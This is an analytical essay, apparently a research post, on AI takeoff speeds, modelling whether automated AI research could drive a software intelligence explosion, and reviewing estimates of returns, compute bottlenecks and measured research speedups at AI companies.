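*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument against a sudden jump. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful one, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. That version would already be extremely valuable, and would transform the world before the better one arrived. Similarly, if a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on a somewhat weaker AI that earned huge profits. Christiano expects world economic output to double within some four-year period before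 it first doubles within one year.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will exist but doubts that they will matter much. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones and grows exponentially if it produces 1.001. He also argues that a product with 95% of the ideas behind a successful technology rarely has even 10% of its impact. For example, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind's AlphaGo used few new techniques but played Go far better than earlier progress had led people to expect.

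These examples show that impact can change suddenly when the underlying technology changes only a little. They are weaker evidence that learning efficiency would change suddenly, since pretraining loss usually falls smoothly and has no equivalent of a chain reaction's critical point. Feedback from AI systems that do research could create such a point, but the cause of the jump would then be that feedback rather than a single discovery.

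Even in Go, programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero's results that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times more compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. A developer that already had the chips could make the same progress much faster.

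Byrnes expects the new method to need zero to two years and zero to 30 person-years of research to mature after it first does something that clearly points toward human-level AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, language models cross the same gap with millions of person-years of research. Byrnes's estimate is lower because he thinks language models gain most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so by the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to surpass people.

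Greenblatt thinks developers would find ways to use an immature version sooner. They could combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, even if the brain does not learn that way. The first useful version might be 1,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time. So Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. This seems more likely than Byrnes's account, because companies with spare chips have a strong incentive to pay for an inefficient early version. But a year or two would still be short compared with the decade over which Transformers developed.

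### When the computing power is already there

A scale-dependent gain usually grows slowly, because it increases only as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by 63% a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain would take almost five years to reach 100-fold, which would leave plenty of time for developers to notice it and for competitors to copy it.

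That protection disappears if the large computers exist before the idea does. Suppose that someone discovers a method today that merely equals the Transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but whose advantage then grows with compute as C^0.39, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 6 |
| 10²³ | 36 |
| 10²⁵ | 220 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

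If developers had made the discovery when their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, they would have needed almost 13 years of 4-fold annual growth in compute to reach the bottom of the table. A company that already has the chips could get there in less than a year, because it needs only a few tests and one large run. The gain would be too large to ignore in the test at 10²¹ FLOP, and even the test at 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 2% of the largest run's compute.

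The example assumes that the trend continues over nearly eight orders of magnitude and that nothing goes wrong at larger sizes. New designs often need different settings as they grow, and some become unstable, so the first large version would probably be well short of the best. But even a tenth of the possible gain would be 100-fold. Such a method would also look worse than the Transformer in runs smaller than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so researchers with small budgets might reject it. The longer it went unnoticed, the more computing power would be available when someone tested it at a larger scale, and the bigger the jump would be.

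OpenAI's models of 2026 may be the closest real example. If the company applied two years of delayed research and compute growth at once, its effective compute could have risen about 100-fold within a year. Yet public capability scores stayed on their earlier trend. A large gain in pretraining therefore need not produce an equally large jump in the models' observable capabilities.

### Whether one developer could keep it

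The discoverer would need to keep the idea secret long enough to test it and complete a large training run. DeepSeek took about four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own, which is roughly as long as the largest runs last, so a lead of one model generation is plausible. A longer lead would be harder to keep because a single powerful idea is the easiest kind to pass on.

Byrnes's scenario would make secrecy easier in some ways, because a small team that needed only a few chips could finish training within weeks, without raising money or releasing a weaker product that might alert competitors. But Byrnes also estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew the method, and observes that many of the researchers looking for alternatives to language models publish their experiments and code. Competitors might therefore learn the crucial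 idea as soon as it was published.

### The most doubtful premise

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that one idea will supply most of the gain. A 100-fold improvement may well be possible, given the history of the Transformer and the lower estimates of the brain's computation. A developer could apply it quickly in existing data centers, and a few months of secrecy would be enough for a temporary lead. But if the improvement consists of dozens of separate discoveries, developers will normally find and use them over several years, as they have with most improvements since 2017. The discoveries would cause a jump only if a company saved them up and applied them together.

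A single experiment could make a sudden jump seem more likely if it showed one new method beating a well-tuned Transformer at least tenfold on the same data, with an advantage that grew across several model sizes. This would take runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute large companies use. A system that learned unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person, after training on a handful of chips, would be even stronger evidence and would support Byrnes's view in particular.

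If OpenAI or Magic published how much each change contributed to its recent gains, and none contributed more than 2-fold, it would be harder to argue that large total gains depend on single breakthroughs. This would not change Byrnes's view much, because Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI, probably 5 to 25 years from now. The more relevant test would be whether that kind of AI spends years as a useful but inefficient supplement to language models, as Greenblatt's argument implies, or goes from obscurity to superhuman performance within two years.

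## Whether automated research could sustain an intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, the better software makes them more productive researchers, and progress keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. AI could change enormously within a year or two this way. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, stress that each improvement can be of the usual size, as long as it helps the next ones arrive sooner.

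Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), some apply it to any contribution that AI makes to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or for research that no longer needs people. The difference matters because AI could double the speed of research once without causing any further acceleration.

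### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists often model research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries.

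Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to R^λ/A^(1−φ). For that rate to stay steady, research effort has to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Under those conditions, the returns parameter r is

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R) = λ/(1−φ)

An r of 1.3 means that each doubling of research effort brings 1.3 doublings of efficiency.

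If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). It rises as A grows if φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1 when φ < 1.

This step assumes that improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, or make them more capable, by as much as they reduce training compute. Training efficiency and running efficiency often improve together, but not always.

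The table shows what the equation implies if λ is 1:

| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold), as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1% longer | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 |
| 1.3 | 15% shorter | 5.4 |
| 1.6 | 23% shorter | 4.0 |

If the first doubling took four months, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 22 months with an r of 1.3 and eight years with an r of 0.8. Values just either side of the threshold at 1, such as 0.99 and 1.01, give almost the same result over the first ten doublings and lead to quite different outcomes only in the very long run.

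Research would also speed up as soon as AI systems replaced people, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson expect that companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If r is below 1, progress would jump to a much higher speed and then gradually slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

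### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing efficiency gains in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. Whitfill, Cunningham and seven other economists also suggest values for the parameters in a 2026 paper, but they call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models improve. They do not think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

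The estimates of efficiency gains discussed earlier vary enough that r could be above or below 1. The next table converts some of them into values of r under two assumptions about research effort. Effort might double every year if measured by the number of researchers, or grow fourfold a year, as frontier training compute has, if measured by compute for experiments.

| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort grows fourfold each year |
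|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes only, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Recipes and data, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Pretraining loss, Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| All of training, Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The growth rates for effort are illustrative, but using the higher rate instead of the lower one halves r. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of people doing research. If experiments matter as much as people do, and compute for experiments has grown faster than the workforce, their method overestimates r.

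### Correcting for larger training runs

Some of the gains in the table also depended on training runs getting larger, and training runs would hardly grow in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this dependence on scale inflates r.

In the example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it trains another with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of 3.3. But some of the new methods work better in larger runs. If the company used the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

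Because r compares growth rates, the correction uses logarithms:

ln 2.5 / ln 3.33 ≈ 0.76

This lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 1.3 falls to 0.99, just below the threshold, while an estimate of 1.6 falls to 1.2 and still implies acceleration.

Davidson thinks the real correction is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Once a company has adopted a method, both the old and new recipes in its next comparison include it, so later growth in the method's advantage doesn't count as new progress. If the methods in the example arrived evenly over the year and the company measured its gains every quarter, the correction would be about 7% instead of 24%, and an r of 1.3 would fall only to 1.2.

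The correction can be much larger for estimates that cover many years. Forethought's doubling times for 2017 to 2025 are 7 months with growing compute and 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the second figure instead of the first would cut r by 46%, which would lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.86. OpenAI's long-run estimate for image classifiers is an exception, because the later models in that study reached the same accuracy with smaller training runs.

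So the size of the correction depends on who measured the gains. Davidson's reasoning applies well to companies' internal figures, including the rumored gains of 10-fold a year that Davidson suspects come from comparisons of this kind. It applies less well to estimates from public records, where the reference is often many years old.

Josephson argues that constant compute would also make new discoveries harder. The largest gains have needed a lot of compute to find and confirm, and nearly all the examples Josephson's team found were the Transformer or its derivatives. Automated researchers could make many small improvements and still rarely find a large one. Another reason to expect a lower r is that each increase in compute has let researchers work at an unexplored size, where some improvements were probably easy to find. With constant compute, they would have to keep searching at sizes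 already explored.

Forethought takes a similar view of scale dependence but draws a different conclusion. If each size of training run has its own pool of possible improvements, today's developers may have a much richer pool than their predecessors did. Scale dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, but it would then also make the historical value of r a poor guide to future progress.

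### When researchers outnumber experiments

The simple model leaves out the compute that researchers need to test ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while this compute stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how well extra labor can replace it. They calculate research effort from compute K and labor L with a standard formula:

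R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. If σ is high, they can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments or using smaller ones. The table shows how much research effort grows when only labor increases, with γ set to 0.5:

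| σ | 100 times as much labor | 10,000 times as much labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |

If σ is greater than 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, the threshold for r rises to 2 with these weights. If σ is less than 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ above 1, meaning percentage gains get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

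They estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it could replace labor.

When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

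Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI, that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of frontier runs should not have changed the answer. The data also come from companies where people did nearly all the research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with 10,000 times as much labor.

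Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This helps with improvements that developers can test at a fixed level of performance. It does not help when a test needs almost as much compute as the largest training run, because the number of such tests depends on the number of chips, not on software efficiency. The compute bottleneck therefore matters most for gains that developers can detect only in very large runs.

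### Training time and data

Automated researchers would also have to wait for new models to train. The largest runs take three to four months each, so a company could complete only three or four a year, one after another. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can shorten the runs, but the more of a gain a developer uses to save time, the less is left to improve the model. With a tenfold gain, for example, a developer could shorten a four-month run to under six weeks and roughly triple its effective compute. Between the large runs, developers could improve post-training or the programs that let a model use tools.

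Data could be a tighter limit. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, better data saved more compute than better recipes did, but developers can gain only a limited amount by filtering the same web text. AI systems can write new training text, but this uses compute that the automated researchers also need. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Learning skills such as managing a factory requires feedback from the real world, which more efficient software would do little to speed up.

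An explosion might therefore produce systems that are far better at AI research than at most other work. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson argues that neither this gap nor a shortage of data would stop the explosion. That seems plausible for the feedback loop, since much of AI research is programming with measurable results, but it is less convincing as a prediction about how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

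The podcast also discusses how far efficiency could rise. One estimate, based on the Chinchilla scaling law, implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate. Nobody has tested the law near that combination of model size and data.

### Whether AI could quickly find what people missed

Automated researchers could start with gains that people have overlooked. Finding mistakes like the oversized models of 2020 to 2022 or the old bug in PyTorch requires more patience than compute. A company with thousands of capable agents could retune every setting and check every line of its training code, perhaps within weeks.

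But it could collect these gains only once. For a few months, efficiency would rise quickly and r would look high, even if new ideas were as hard to find as before. A backlog of delayed improvements, which is gw's explanation for OpenAI's falling loss in 2026, would produce a similar pattern.

The evidence on what agents can do is changing quickly. In a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR measured the "expenditure horizon" of several agents, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000, while a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labor. The better agents were good value on small budgets but then ran short of useful ideas. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would have needed far fewer of them.

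Newer models are better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

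If this result held for frontier research, automated researchers could learn as much from a company's existing chips as human researchers would from 2.3 times as many. That would ease the compute bottleneck even if σ were close to zero. However, good judgment can't eliminate every experiment, so the doubling must eventually stop. Eight tasks are also too few to show how well AI would find gains that appear only in large runs.

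Pachocki has made one of the most optimistic forecasts, that an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. There are some signs of progress toward it. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and that its coding agent Codex had contributed to insights about pretraining.

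Pachocki compares the possible avalanche to the recent one in mathematics, but new pretraining methods are harder to test than proofs. A computer can check a formal proof without training a model, while showing that a training method works at a useful size takes a series of training runs. AI's success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that it can find original ideas than that it can turn them into better models within months.

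According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the months after February 2026, the company would reach 0.70 by early February 2027 and 0.68 by the end of March. Reaching that range in 2027 would require only that the current trend continue, so it would not be a sign of an avalanche. A much steeper fall would be a better sign, especially if training compute grew no faster than before.

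### How much AI has already sped up research

METR made the closest outside examination of whether AI is speeding up a company's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

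Their main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

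The estimate of 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was merely late to benefit from reinforcement learning, and says the overall frontier has not sped up twice. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as the original trend.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude's 26% took none of the staff's time and nothing else changed, the company would get about 1.35 times as much done. Doubling its output would also require AI to speed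 up the work that people still led.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree. One reader objects that making code easier to produce lets a team try more ideas without finding good ones any more often, which would increase the amount of code far more than it increased progress.

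These figures suggest that research effort has increased, but they don't measure r. An explosion also requires the resulting improvements to keep increasing research effort by enough to overcome diminishing returns. A single doubling of speed could come from a feedback loop with an r of 0.5 or 1.5.

### Whether outsiders would see an explosion begin

An acceleration would be hard to recognize in its first year. If r is 1.3 and efficiency first doubles in four months, then after a year it would be 13 times its starting value, compared with 8 times if it had kept doubling every four months. Outside estimates of efficiency vary so widely that few people could tell those two paths apart. After 18 months the difference would be obvious, with efficiency at about 115 times its starting value instead of 23, and the accelerating path would pass 1,000 times less than four months later.

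Outsiders would probably see these changes late. Capability scores measure progress only after a company has built it into a model, and the company may not release that model. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster for about nine months without any visible break in those scores. Spending on agents may give an earlier hint, although it measures research inputs rather than results. A chart shared by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

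Companies may also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the speedup of its research from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup had plausibly exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

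*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so widely that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. AI companies could run the most useful ones, and they already have much of the other information. Davidson wants them to publish efficiency gains at constant compute, and the economics paper that Whitfill and Cunningham discuss includes a wish list of data. Four kinds of data would be particularly informative:

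- The gain of each quarter's training recipe over the previous quarter's, with both trained at the same compute. This would give the growth rate of efficiency without the inflation from larger runs.
- The compute used for experiments, along with the number of human researchers and the amount of work done by agents. This would give the growth of research effort, the other half of r.
- Results from similar research projects that had different amounts of AI labor and compute. These would show how well one can replace the other, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from historical spending.
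- The compute that a better model needs to make a given amount of research progress, compared with its predecessor. This would measure the feedback itself.

A company could publish most of these as ratios without revealing how its methods work. It would have to publish them every few months, because most of the acceleration in the example above could happen before an annual report came out.
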